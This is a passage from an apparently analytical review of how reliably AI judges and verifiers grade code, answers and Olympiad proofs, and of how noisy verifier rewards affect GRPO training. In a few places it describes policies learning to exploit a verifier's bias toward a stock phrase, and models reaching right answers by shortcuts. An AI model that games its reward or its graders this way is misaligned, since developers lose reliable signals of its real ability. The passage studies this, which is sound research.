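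Even the reasoning judges did badly on the pairs labelled hard. Thirteen of the 17 scored below 50 per cent on the hard part of the code-writing task, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62.24 per cent. But Jiang and colleagues defined a pair's difficulty by how many top-performing judges got it wrong. This lowers those judges' scores on the hard part even if some of their mistakes were due to chance, so the scores do not measure how well judges do on difficult programming problems.

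Bad luck alone would not lower the scores of judges that were not used to choose the hard pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash does not reason at length and was probably not among the top performers, yet it scored 43.37 per cent on these pairs. Different judges therefore seem to make the same mistakes on them. Some labels could also be wrong, if a faulty program happened to pass every test.

Judges' accuracy still differed by up to 14 percentage points depending on whether the correct program came first or second. A 14-point difference means that the judge changed its verdict on at least 14 per cent of the pairs when the order was swapped. RM-R1's larger version and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second answer in all three tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected by order.

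Accuracy depended even more on which model had written the code. Across 12 judges, it averaged 79.49 per cent on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.34 on programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.11 on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.46 per cent on Claude's programs and 72.85 on its own. Jiang and colleagues suggest that coding style or formatting may influence the judges. A simpler explanation for the overall pattern is that stronger models make subtler mistakes, as Zhou and colleagues found in mathematics. The problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only on some attempts may also have been harder.

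When reasoning judges scored one program at a time from 1 to 5, about half the pairs ended in a tie. Qwen 3 32B scored the correct program higher in 39.47 per cent of pairs and gave both programs the same score in 49.16 per cent. Breaking the ties at random would give it an accuracy of about 64 per cent, 11 points lower than when it compared the programs directly. Training methods that score each answer separately may therefore lose much of the gain from reasoning.

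In the other experiment, a judge succeeded only if it preferred a correct program to every incorrect one among five attempts at the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 81.92 per cent of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the programs, but in 42.46 per cent when Gemini wrote them itself.

### Problems at today's limit

JudgeBench no longer measures how well judges do on problems that are hard for current models. Its questions were chosen because GPT-4o answered them inconsistently in 2024. A model that now solves nearly all such questions can judge most of the pairs by comparing the final answers with its own, so its score is little evidence of how well it judges questions it can't answer reliably. The pairs and labels have also been public since October 2024, so later models may have seen them in training, and there is no way to tell from a high score whether they did.

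JudgeBench's method would still produce a demanding test if a current model wrote the answers. Tan and colleagues saw Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fall sharply on pairs it had written itself, and CodeJudgeBench shows that reasoning judges' scores also depend on which model wrote the answers. Judges that were close to perfect on JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs scored well below perfect when newer models wrote the programs.

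Results on other tasks also differ from the JudgeBench scores. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports how well models find faulty steps in solutions from the Hard2Verify test, with reasoning effort set to high. On a combined measure out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Opus was usually right when it reported a fault but missed more than a third of them. GPT-5.4 scored 14 points higher than Gemini here, although it had scored 15 points lower on JudgeBench with its reasoning switched off. Both the task and the amount of reasoning had changed, so the reversal cannot be attributed to either one alone. Still, Gemini's 96.4 per cent on JudgeBench would have been a poor guide to how many of these faults it could find.

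## The view that a reward barely better than chance is still enough to learn from

A judge that is right on 57 per cent of pairs is a poor guide to any single answer, but training adds up the effects of many verdicts. If those verdicts favour correct answers even slightly, the errors may cancel out while the small advantage accumulates. On this view, a near-chance judge slows learning but does not stop it. Rad and colleagues give the mathematical case, asking whether errors in the reward change only how fast a policy improves or also where it ends up.

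### The average push towards correct answers

Take one problem and a policy that answers it wrongly a share p of the time. A verifier gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each answer it rejects. A correct answer then earns the true positive rate (TPR) on average and an incorrect one earns the false positive rate (FPR), so Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR, is the average difference in reward between them. The mean reward over all the policy's answers is

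q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR = TPR − Jp

and because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).

After GRPO's usual scaling, the expected advantages are

correct answer: (TPR − q) / σ = Jp / σ

incorrect answer: (FPR − q) / σ = −J(1 − p) / σ

and the gap between them is J/σ.

To get from this gap to a change in p, Rad and colleagues write p as the logistic function of an adjustable number z inside the policy, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An average update changes z by −η p(1 − p) J/σ, where η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) appears because GRPO learns by comparing correct with incorrect answers, and it has the most to compare when the two are equally common. A small change in z then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Treating the number of updates t as continuous gives

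dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the policy gives both correct and incorrect answers. If J is above 0, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, however small J is. If J is exactly 0, the updates average to zero and p changes only through random sampling. If J is below 0, more training pushes the share of wrong answers towards 100 per cent.

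Rad and colleagues extend the equation to cover the several correct methods and many kinds of wrong answer that real policies produce. J still determines the direction of learning, but learning is slower when the wrong answers are spread over many kinds. The policy gradually settles on whichever correct method it used most often at the start.

### From pairwise accuracy to speed

For a verifier that marks the two answers in a pair separately, with independent errors, and tosses a coin if it accepts both or neither, pairwise accuracy is 50 per cent plus half of J. Rad and colleagues do not draw this link, but it follows from adding the chance of accepting only the correct answer to half the chance of a coin toss:

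TPR(1 − FPR) + ½[TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR)] = (1 + J)/2

An accuracy of 57 per cent therefore means J = 0.14, and 50 per cent means J = 0.

A judge that can only compare answers can also supply a reward, for example by giving an answer 1 if it beats another drawn at random from the same group. When both answers are correct or both are incorrect, each wins half the time on average, so a correct answer's expected reward is higher than an incorrect one's by the judge's pairwise accuracy minus one half. Learning therefore again requires the judge's accuracy to be above 50 per cent.

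A verifier that accepts 57 per cent of correct answers and 43 per cent of incorrect ones has J = 0.14, the difference between the two rates. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, the standard deviation of the reward, σ, is 0.5 with either this verifier or a perfect one. The policy therefore learns about 7 times (1/0.14) more slowly with this verifier than with a perfect one.

The slowdown is much greater on a problem that the policy solves 2 per cent of the time. A perfect verifier rewards few answers, so σ is only 0.14, and dividing by σ increases the weight of each reward. The noisy verifier accepts 43 per cent of answers, nearly all of them wrong, so its σ is 0.495. J/σ is therefore 1/0.14, or 7.1, for the perfect verifier and 0.14/0.495, or 0.28, for the noisy one, so learning is about 25 times slower with the noisy verifier.

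The table gives the same calculation for other verifiers that err equally often on correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how many times slower the policy learns than with a perfect verifier.

| Pairwise accuracy, per cent | J | Policy solves the problem 50 per cent of the time | Policy solves the problem 2 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.02 | 50 | 179 |
| 57 | 0.14 | 7.1 | 25 |
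| 67 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| 80 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 95 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

GPT-4o's best original score on JudgeBench, 56.57 per cent, would put it near the second row. But two-order scoring lowered that figure, and the later test with one verdict per pair gave 66.7 per cent, which would put it near the third row. The choice of scoring rule therefore changes the expected delay in training with such a judge by a factor of more than two.

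Rad and colleagues summarise the slowdown as 1/J, so that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the computation needed. This formula leaves out σ, so it is exact for Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. With ordinary GRPO, it underestimates the slowdown on hard problems and in the last stage of training. Raising the share of correct answers from 2 to 50 per cent would take about 15 times as many updates with the 57 per cent verifier as with a perfect one. Near the end of training, ten times as many updates cut the remaining errors a hundredfold with a perfect verifier, but only tenfold with one that sometimes rejects correct answers. The policies trained with these two verifiers become equally accurate only if training continues indefinitely.

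Pairwise accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error the verifier makes. A verifier that accepts 14 per cent of correct answers and no wrong ones also has J = 0.14, but by the equation, learning on the 2 per cent problem is only 2.7 times slower than with a perfect verifier. With one that accepts every correct answer and 86 per cent of the wrong ones, J is the same but learning is about 18 times slower. On problems that the policy nearly always solves, rejecting correct answers does more harm than accepting wrong ones.

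The equation assumes very large groups of answers, and these contrasts mostly disappear when the groups are small. If the policy writes 8 answers to the 2 per cent problem, about 85 per cent of the groups contain no correct answer, so even a perfect verifier has nothing to reward in them. Working through the possible groups of 8 gives a slowdown of 7 to 10 times for all three imperfect verifiers.

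Small groups also make individual updates unreliable. The 57 per cent verifier gives more wrong verdicts than right about 22 per cent of the time in a group of 8, compared with about 2 per cent over 200 answers. Rad and colleagues compare this randomness to genetic drift in a small population. The randomness averages out over larger groups or more updates, but a developer has to pay for those.

### A good average with bad verdicts on hard problems

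Suppose half the problems in a training set are easy to judge and half are hard. The verifier's pairwise accuracy is 70 per cent on the easy half and 44 per cent on the hard half, which averages 57 per cent. J is then 0.4 on the easy half, where by the equation the policy improves, and −0.12 on the hard half, where it gets worse. Someone who measured only the average accuracy would expect slow progress on both.

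Zhou and colleagues' results make this pattern plausible. The verifiers they tested rejected more correct answers as problems got harder, and fell below chance on the hardest language problems.

The equation also implies that this would do limited damage at first. Accuracy on a problem that the policy solves 2 per cent of the time, with J at −0.12, would change more than 500 times more slowly than accuracy on one it solves half the time, with J at 0.4, because of the factor p²(1 − p)². Early in training, average accuracy could rise steadily while accuracy on the hard problems hardly changed.

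Later in training, once the policy solves the easier problems nearly every time, it has little left to learn from them, and further progress has to come from harder ones. If the verifier's J is zero or negative on those harder problems, progress stops at about the limit of the verifier's own ability. A weak reward would then be enough for the policy to learn what the verifier can already recognise, but not to go far beyond it.

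The equation cannot settle the question, because it assumes that the policy learns each problem separately. A real policy uses the same parameters for all problems, so practice on easy ones may teach it methods that also solve hard ones, even if the verifier judges the hard ones badly. A faulty method that the verifier rewards on hard problems may also spread to the others.

### When the assumptions fail

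The equation assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Suppose the verifier accepts 95 per cent of wrong answers that use a certain stock phrase and 37 per cent of other wrong answers. If a tenth of the wrong answers use the phrase, the false positive rate is still about 43 per cent, and with a true positive rate of 57 per cent, J is still 0.14. But the policy gets more reward on average for wrong answers with the phrase than for correct answers. Accuracy may rise at first, as the policy produces fewer of the other wrong answers. As the phrase spreads, the false positive rate rises and J eventually turns negative.

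Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet extended the theory to errors of this kind, which a policy can learn to exploit under GRPO. The equation gives the direction of learning only for the current value of J, and a J that is positive at the start of training may not stay positive. J can also change without exploitation. As the policy improves, its remaining mistakes may become harder to spot, as they did for the stronger generators in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

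A second assumption is that the policy sometimes produces a correct answer. If it never does, p is 1 and the equation gives no change for any value of J. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can make correct reasoning more frequent but cannot reliably create reasoning that the policy never produces.

When all 8 answers in a group are wrong, a perfect verifier rejects them all and GRPO leaves the policy unchanged. The 57 per cent verifier accepts some and rejects others in about 99 per cent of such groups, so GRPO reinforces some wrong answers over others for no reason. On the 2 per cent problem, most updates do this.

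The third assumption is that nothing limits how far training can move the policy. Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those it had before training. The policy then settles where the effect of the reward balances the effect of the penalty, and a smaller J weakens the effect of the reward. Rad and colleagues show that if J is positive, the policy ends up better than it started but not perfect.

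The difference can be large. If the penalty is set so that a perfect verifier raises the share of correct answers from 50 to 90 per cent, then by their equation, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the 57 per cent verifier would raise it only to about 62 per cent. On a problem the policy initially solves 2 per cent of the time, the perfect verifier would raise that to about 44 per cent and the 57 per cent verifier to 2.1 per cent. Further training would not close either gap, so in this case the noise does change the outcome.

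The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing completely when J is negative, which limits the damage but can't make a misleading verifier useful.

Even without a penalty, developers stop training at some point, so slower learning often means a worse final policy. If training with an imperfect verifier takes 25 times as many updates as training with a perfect one, the policy will end up far behind on the same budget.

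### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the verifier errs in each direction, a simple formula removes the bias from the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward r with

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. The denominator is J. With rates of 43 per cent in both directions, an accepted answer gets (1 − 0.43)/0.14, or about 4.07, and a rejected one gets −0.43/0.14, or about −3.07. A correct answer then earns 0.57 × 4.07 − 0.43 × 3.07 = 1 on average, and an incorrect one earns 0.43 × 4.07 − 0.57 × 3.07 = 0. These are the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

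The corrected rewards are right on average, but individual rewards are very noisy. The standard deviation is √(TPR(1 − TPR))/J for a correct answer and √(FPR(1 − FPR))/J for an incorrect one. In the example both are about 3.5, although the true rewards are only 0 and 1. At J = 0.02, the standard deviation is about 25. The correction increases the average difference between correct and incorrect answers, but it increases the noise by the same factor. The number of verdicts needed to average the noise down to a fixed level grows as 1/J², so halving J quadruples it. At J = 0, the correction is undefined because it divides by zero.

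Errors in the estimated rates also matter more as J shrinks. If the developer in the example estimates both error rates at 46 per cent instead of 43, the estimated J falls from 0.14 to 0.08, and the difference between the corrected rewards for acceptance and rejection grows from about 7 to 12.5. If both estimates were above 50 per cent, the estimated J would be negative and every reward would be reversed. Cai and colleagues require this denominator to be positive and set a minimum for it in their code.

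The correction would have no effect in standard GRPO. It subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, and GRPO cancels both constants when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues instead compare each corrected reward with the average of the others in the group and divide by a scale that does not depend on the current group. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives a related correction that is exact for Dr. GRPO but only approximate for GRPO, because the standard deviation has to be estimated from the same noisy rewards.

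A second method from Cai and colleagues avoids dividing by J and needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It gives accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected answers a weight of FNR − 1, which are 0.43 and −0.57 in the example. Correct answers then have an average weight of 0, and incorrect ones −0.14, or −J. On average, the policy moves in the right direction by moving away from incorrect answers. This method is more stable than the first, but the average update still shrinks with J, so learning remains slow.

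Both methods, like the equation for p, assume that the verifier's errors do not depend on features of an answer other than its correctness. If the verifier favours a certain phrase, some bias remains after the correction. Cai and colleagues show that the size of this bias depends on how strongly the verdicts and the direction of the update vary together among equally correct answers.

Finding the error rates is the harder practical problem. Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random tenth of the rejected answers. This suits a rule-based checker for mathematics, which seldom accepts a wrong answer and mostly errs by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. A near-chance judge on hard problems also accepts many wrong answers, and a second judge may well make the same mistakes. Measuring the first judge's error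 rates requires a set of hard problems with trusted answers.

Those rates would also have to be measured on problems of the right difficulty. Suppose a developer corrects the rewards in the earlier example using the average J of 0.14, when the true values are 0.4 on easy problems and −0.12 on hard ones. Dividing by 0.14 makes the average update larger without changing its direction, so the policy gets worse on the hard problems faster than before. A developer who knew that J was negative on those problems could reverse the verdicts there to get a useful reward.

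## Whether the failure returns on harder problems

The best judges of 2026 make few mistakes on JudgeBench, but most of its questions are no longer hard for them. If judges cannot check what they cannot solve, near-chance scores should return on problems that current models find hard. If long reasoning overcomes this weakness, accuracy should stay high on those problems. Neither prediction fits all the evidence. On Olympiad proofs, strong judges score well above chance, but they accept enough wrong proofs to be unreliable where correct proofs are rare. Near-chance scores return in some harder tests, most clearly when the judge is weaker than the models that wrote the answers.

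### Judging Olympiad proofs

Mathematical Olympiads ask for proofs, which human graders mark from 0 to 7. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges of proofs that language models had written and experts had graded. Two were leading commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four were smaller open models. In two of the three collections of proofs, only a full 7 points counted as correct, while the third had correct or incorrect labels. The judges saw one proof at a time, without a reference solution.

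Balanced accuracy, averaged over the collections and three prompts, ranged from 76.6 per cent for Qwen 3.5 35B to 87.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low reasoning setting. Chance is 50 per cent, so all these judges scored far above it.

One strict prompt told the judges to check each proof step by step. It cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 per cent because it led the model to reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2 judged the same proofs much better with other prompts, so a low score does not always mean that a judge lacks the mathematical ability to check proofs.

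The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. Naik and colleagues describe two ways GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did this. Sometimes it repeated the flawed step in its own reasoning and called it valid. Other times it made up the justification that the proof lacked and gave the proof credit for it. A judge that is good at solving problems may be especially prone to the second mistake, since it can fill more gaps.

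Judges did worse when they had to decide how many points a flawed proof deserved. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as logical gaps and misapplied theorems, in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). This gave 48 solutions, nearly all of them flawed. The team measured agreement between models' and experts' grades with quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size in points. Chance agreement is again 0.

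Agreement between the experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53. GPT-4o averaged 0.06 with them and 0.04 without them, so its grades were close to chance. Even with the marking scheme, it gave about 3 points too many on average.

A kappa of 0.53 is poor for a grader but well above chance. A judge could also find every planted error and still score badly by deducting the wrong number of points, so the test measures something different from the ability to tell correct proofs from incorrect ones.

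### Wrong proofs of very hard problems

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models are more than 90 per cent accurate on ProofBench, one of the collections that Naik and colleagues used. However, GPT-5 did less well as a judge when Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS write 24 proofs for each of two hard problems, numbers 5 and 6 of the 2025 USAMO. All 48 proofs contained critical errors, but GPT-5, grading with high reasoning effort, accepted 7 of them. Showing it a reference solution or taking the majority of five verdicts did not fix the problem. GPT-5 is much stronger than GPT-OSS, so these mistakes can't be explained by the generator being more capable than the judge.

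GPT-5 rejected 41 of the 48 wrong proofs, an accuracy of 85.4 per cent (the paper misprints it as 87.2). The set had no correct proofs, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent. It also gives no true positive rate, which is needed to tell how far GPT-5 was from chance. The false positive rate was 14.6 per cent, but with only 48 proofs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 27 per cent. The uncertainty is greater still because the proofs cover only two problems.

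That rate is no higher than judges have shown on a broader range of Olympiad problems. On 1,000 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, which Naik and colleagues also studied, Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning accepted 14 per cent of the flawed ones. They report 5 per cent for GPT-5.2 with high effort but describe 14 per cent as "well below" that figure, so the paper may contain an error. Zhou and colleagues also found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that verifiers caught. A judge can therefore become much less useful on harder problems without accepting a larger share of the wrong proofs, because fewer of the proofs are correct.

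### When correct answers are rare

Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs of problems near the limit of its ability, and 20 of them are correct. Suppose also that the judge accepts 90 per cent of correct proofs and, like GPT-5, 14.6 per cent of incorrect ones. It then accepts 18 of the 20 correct proofs and about 143 of the 980 incorrect ones, so about 11 per cent of the proofs it accepts are correct.

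In general, if a share π of the answers is correct,

share of acceptances that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. The table applies this formula to two judges that both accept 90 per cent of correct answers. All figures are percentages.

| Answers that are correct | Acceptances that are right, if the judge accepts 14.6 per cent of wrong answers | Acceptances that are right, if the judge accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers |
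|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86 | 95 |
| 20 | 61 | 82 |
| 10 | 41 | 67 |
| 2 | 11 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8 |

If only 2 per cent of the answers were correct, the judge could accept no more than about 1 in 490 wrong answers for 90 per cent of the answers it accepted to be correct.

A test made of pairs doesn't reveal this problem, because each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, so half of the answers are correct however hard the questions are. The judge in the example would have a pairwise accuracy of 87.7 per cent, which would make the problem look solved. Every pair also contains a correct answer to find, whereas a developer who samples proofs of a very hard problem may not get any correct ones. If every proof is wrong, as all 48 of the USAMO proofs were, even a perfect ranking puts a wrong proof first.

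Mahdavi and colleagues saw the effect in 204 proofs from recent competitions, few of them correct. Their judge was Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model that reasons at length. With their default prompt and a majority vote over five verdicts, it accepted 99.96 per cent of the correct proofs, but only 22.88 per cent of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt raised that share to 57.58 per cent, but the judge then rejected about one correct proof in eight.

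This matters more for checking a particular proof, where most acceptances need to be right, than for training. According to Rad and colleagues' equation, a policy that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time would still improve with the judge in the example, though about 3.5 times more slowly than with a perfect verifier, as long as the policy does not learn to exploit the judge's errors.

### A balanced test with strong generators

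High accuracy on graded proofs can also come from cues unrelated to the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this on the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of proofs graded by humans. They wrote a rule that rejects every proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise accepts it only if the text contains three dashes in a row. The rule judged 65.07 per cent of proofs correctly, compared with 61.4 per cent for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, separate sections with dashes. A small classifier that used only a numerical summary of each text reached 75.3 per cent, compared with 70.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

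To remove such cues, the team built a set of solutions to 19 competition problems, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect final answers for each problem. Two reasoning models from 2025, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, wrote the solutions. The team chose problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved at least once but in fewer than 70 per cent of attempts. This selection resembles JudgeBench's, but here the judge marks one solution at a time.

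Mahdavi and colleagues report the share of correct solutions that Qwen3-30B accepted and the share of its accepted solutions that were correct. Because the set is balanced, these two figures also determine how many incorrect solutions it accepted. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Prompt | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
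| General-purpose | 74.9 | 53.7 | 61 |
| Default proof prompt | 67.4 | 44.2 | 62 |
| Strict proof prompt | 15.5 | 8.4 | 54 |
| Default proof prompt, after training as a judge | 17.2 | 10.3 | 53 |

These scores are about as close to chance as the ones that caused concern in 2024, even though the judge reasons at length and the scores combine five verdicts per solution. Long reasoning alone is therefore not enough to keep a judge well above chance.

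The last row shows the judge after the team trained it with GRPO on human-graded proofs. On the 204 competition proofs, training raised the share of its acceptances that were right from 22.88 to 54.03 per cent. On the balanced set, that share rose only from 60.41 to 62.59 per cent, which is within the noise. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to notice missing justifications and other faults of style. The trained judge accepted far fewer solutions, both correct and incorrect, which fits that explanation.

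The test used only nineteen problems, and Qwen3-30B is smaller than both models whose solutions it judged. The incapacity view predicts this result for a weaker judge supervising a stronger generator, but the result does not show how a judge as strong as the generators would do. Some of the solutions with correct final answers may contain bad reasoning, in which case the judge was right to reject them. That would not explain its errors with the first two prompts, where it accepted around half of the solutions with wrong final answers.

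### Right answers by invalid methods

Solutions that reach the right answer without a valid derivation seem to be common on hard problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts such as guessing a formula, or trying candidates until one fits without ruling out the others. A panel of AI judges flagged 2.2 per cent of solutions to easy problems, 28.3 per cent at competition level and 37.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. Only leading models attempted the easy problems, so a fairer comparison uses just the strongest version in each model family, which gives rates of 2.2, 16.1 and 26.3 per cent.

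On the harder problems, many of these solutions would have passed a check against an answer key. Of the solutions with the correct final answer, the panel flagged 8.2 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 44.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's.

The panel consisted of strong models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2), so its accuracy is evidence of how well models near the current limit can judge. PhD specialists had labelled solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and found shortcuts in 35.2 per cent of them. The panel agreed with the specialists in 75.4 per cent of cases. It missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the sound solutions, for a balanced accuracy of about 72 per cent, which is unreliable but clearly better than guessing.

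In chemistry, the panel was close to chance. It agreed with the specialists on 64.9 per cent of solutions, while calling every solution sound would have given 67.0 per cent. The published percentages imply that it caught 14 of 32 shortcuts and wrongly flagged 16 of 65 sound solutions. Its balanced accuracy was about 60 per cent, which could be luck with so few cases. The voting rule may have lowered its accuracy, because no model voted on its own solution and the two others both had to flag it. Letting all three vote raised agreement only to 68.7 per cent.

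The chemistry result is a rare case of leading 2026 models judging near chance, but the panel's task was to identify shortcuts, which is not quite the same as judging correctness. Ren and colleagues count a solution as a shortcut if it avoids the skill the problem is meant to test. In one example, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby primes and found six that worked. Multiplying them together proves that the answer is right, because every whole number has only one prime factorisation. Ren and colleagues still class the solution as a hack because it replaces number theory with a search. Some of the disagreement between the panel and the specialists may therefore be about which methods are legitimate. Each label also came from a single specialist.

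### Research mathematics

Research questions are harder still, and few people can tell whether an answer is right. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions that had come up in their own research, kept the answers encrypted for a short time, and later added their solutions and comments. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, say that the mathematicians who set the questions graded the solutions. But the organisers' own report, *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), calls the first batch an informal experiment and says they did not grade the solutions.

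Banerjee and Bhattacharjee used the mathematicians' comments to classify what goes wrong, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the questions. All eight failed, and the researchers judged that each relied on at least one important unjustified claim. One question was whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory and a shifted copy of it agree on which events have probability zero. They do not. One proof relied on the claim that the measure agrees in this way with a simpler, well-understood one, which it described as "a fundamental result". The steps from that claim to the wrong answer were correct, but the claim is false in three dimensions, and the answer depends on that fact. A judge that fails to recognize the claim as false will find no errors in the steps that follow.

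An automatic check searched for phrases such as "well-known", then asked a small model whether the claim needed support. It found a problem in four of the eight proofs, but missed the cases where a proof used a real theorem or formula under conditions where it doesn't hold. The experiment gives little evidence about how often such a check would object to a correct proof, because it used only eight proofs and all of them were wrong.

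For later batches, the First Proof organisers turned to human referees. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), at least two specialists reported on each submission in the second batch. In the third, released in October 2026, a wrong proof could receive a negative score while a blank submission received zero, which accounted for the time referees lose on wrong proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the third batch's 10 problems, the ProofCouncil system solved 9, and the open-weight system Humanize solved none.

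These results measure generators, not AI judges, but they show how much the share of correct answers can vary on the same problems. If a judge had the error rates from the earlier example, about 94 per cent of the proofs it accepted from Astra would be correct, since Astra got 7 in 10 right, but every proof it accepted from Humanize would be wrong, since Humanize got none right. The judge's error rates would probably differ between the two systems, though, because stronger generators tend to make subtler mistakes.

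Human refereeing is hard to extend to large numbers of proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. Many came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without a Lean version could contain issues.

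Errors emerged within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports, citing the website Retraction Watch, that OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others over a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, and a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results had been released without full verification.

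Independent mathematicians have yet to check most of the manuscripts, so three withdrawals out of 722 cannot be read as an error rate, and the release cannot yet be used to test AI judges. Measuring a judge's true and false positive rates would require trusted verdicts on a large sample of the proofs, including those without a Lean version.

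## What reference answers, tools and several judges add

A judge may score near chance because it doesn't know the correct answer or because it can't tell whether a given answer matches it. Giving the judge the correct answer shows which explanation applies. If its accuracy then rises well above chance, the judge could compare answers but couldn't solve the problem itself.

### Judging with a correct answer at hand

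In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges with and without reference answers, mainly on questions about business and finance. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people marked the answers correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges, using a human-written reference answer, their own answer as the reference, or no reference.

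Without a reference, the judges agreed well with the human markers only on questions the judges themselves had answered correctly. With a correct reference, GPT-4o could compare answers well even on questions it had got wrong. On those questions, its kappa for choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer was 0.86 with the human reference and 0.16 with its own answer as the reference. These values would correspond to accuracies of 93 and 58 per cent on balanced pairs without ties.

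The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues also compared references on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. When the judge had got the question wrong, kappa was 0.22 with no reference, 0.57 with a human one, and 0.52 with GPT-4o's verified answer. References that people had deliberately altered to be wrong gave 0.24. When the judge had answered correctly, these wrong references lowered kappa from 0.56 to 0.22. It is therefore risky to use a model's references without checking them, as MT-Bench did. Of its 40 GPT-4 references for these questions, 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

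Even with a correct human-written reference, kappa was higher where the judge had answered the question correctly (0.74) than where it had not (0.57). Using a reference probably takes some of the same knowledge as solving the problem, because the judge has to follow the worked answer and match it to one that is argued differently. Still, the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with a human reference than GPT-4o could without one.

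These results support the view that judges cannot check what they cannot solve, but they also suggest that most of the weakness comes from failing to solve the problems. For other questions, even a perfect solver would lack the necessary data. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices. A program computed the true answers from 45,441 experimental records. Qwen3-14B answered each question with six set-ups for looking up information, and only 20.4 per cent of its 4,530 answers were correct.

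Three judges marked these answers one at a time. They saw the question and answer either alone, with the material retrieved for the answer, or with the answer key. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and of wrong answers that each judge accepted, and the difference between the two, known as Youden's index (J).

| Judge | Information | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
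| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer | 69.3 | 11.1 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 66.8 | 8.9 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 97.7 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer | 58.9 | 45.7 | 0.13 |
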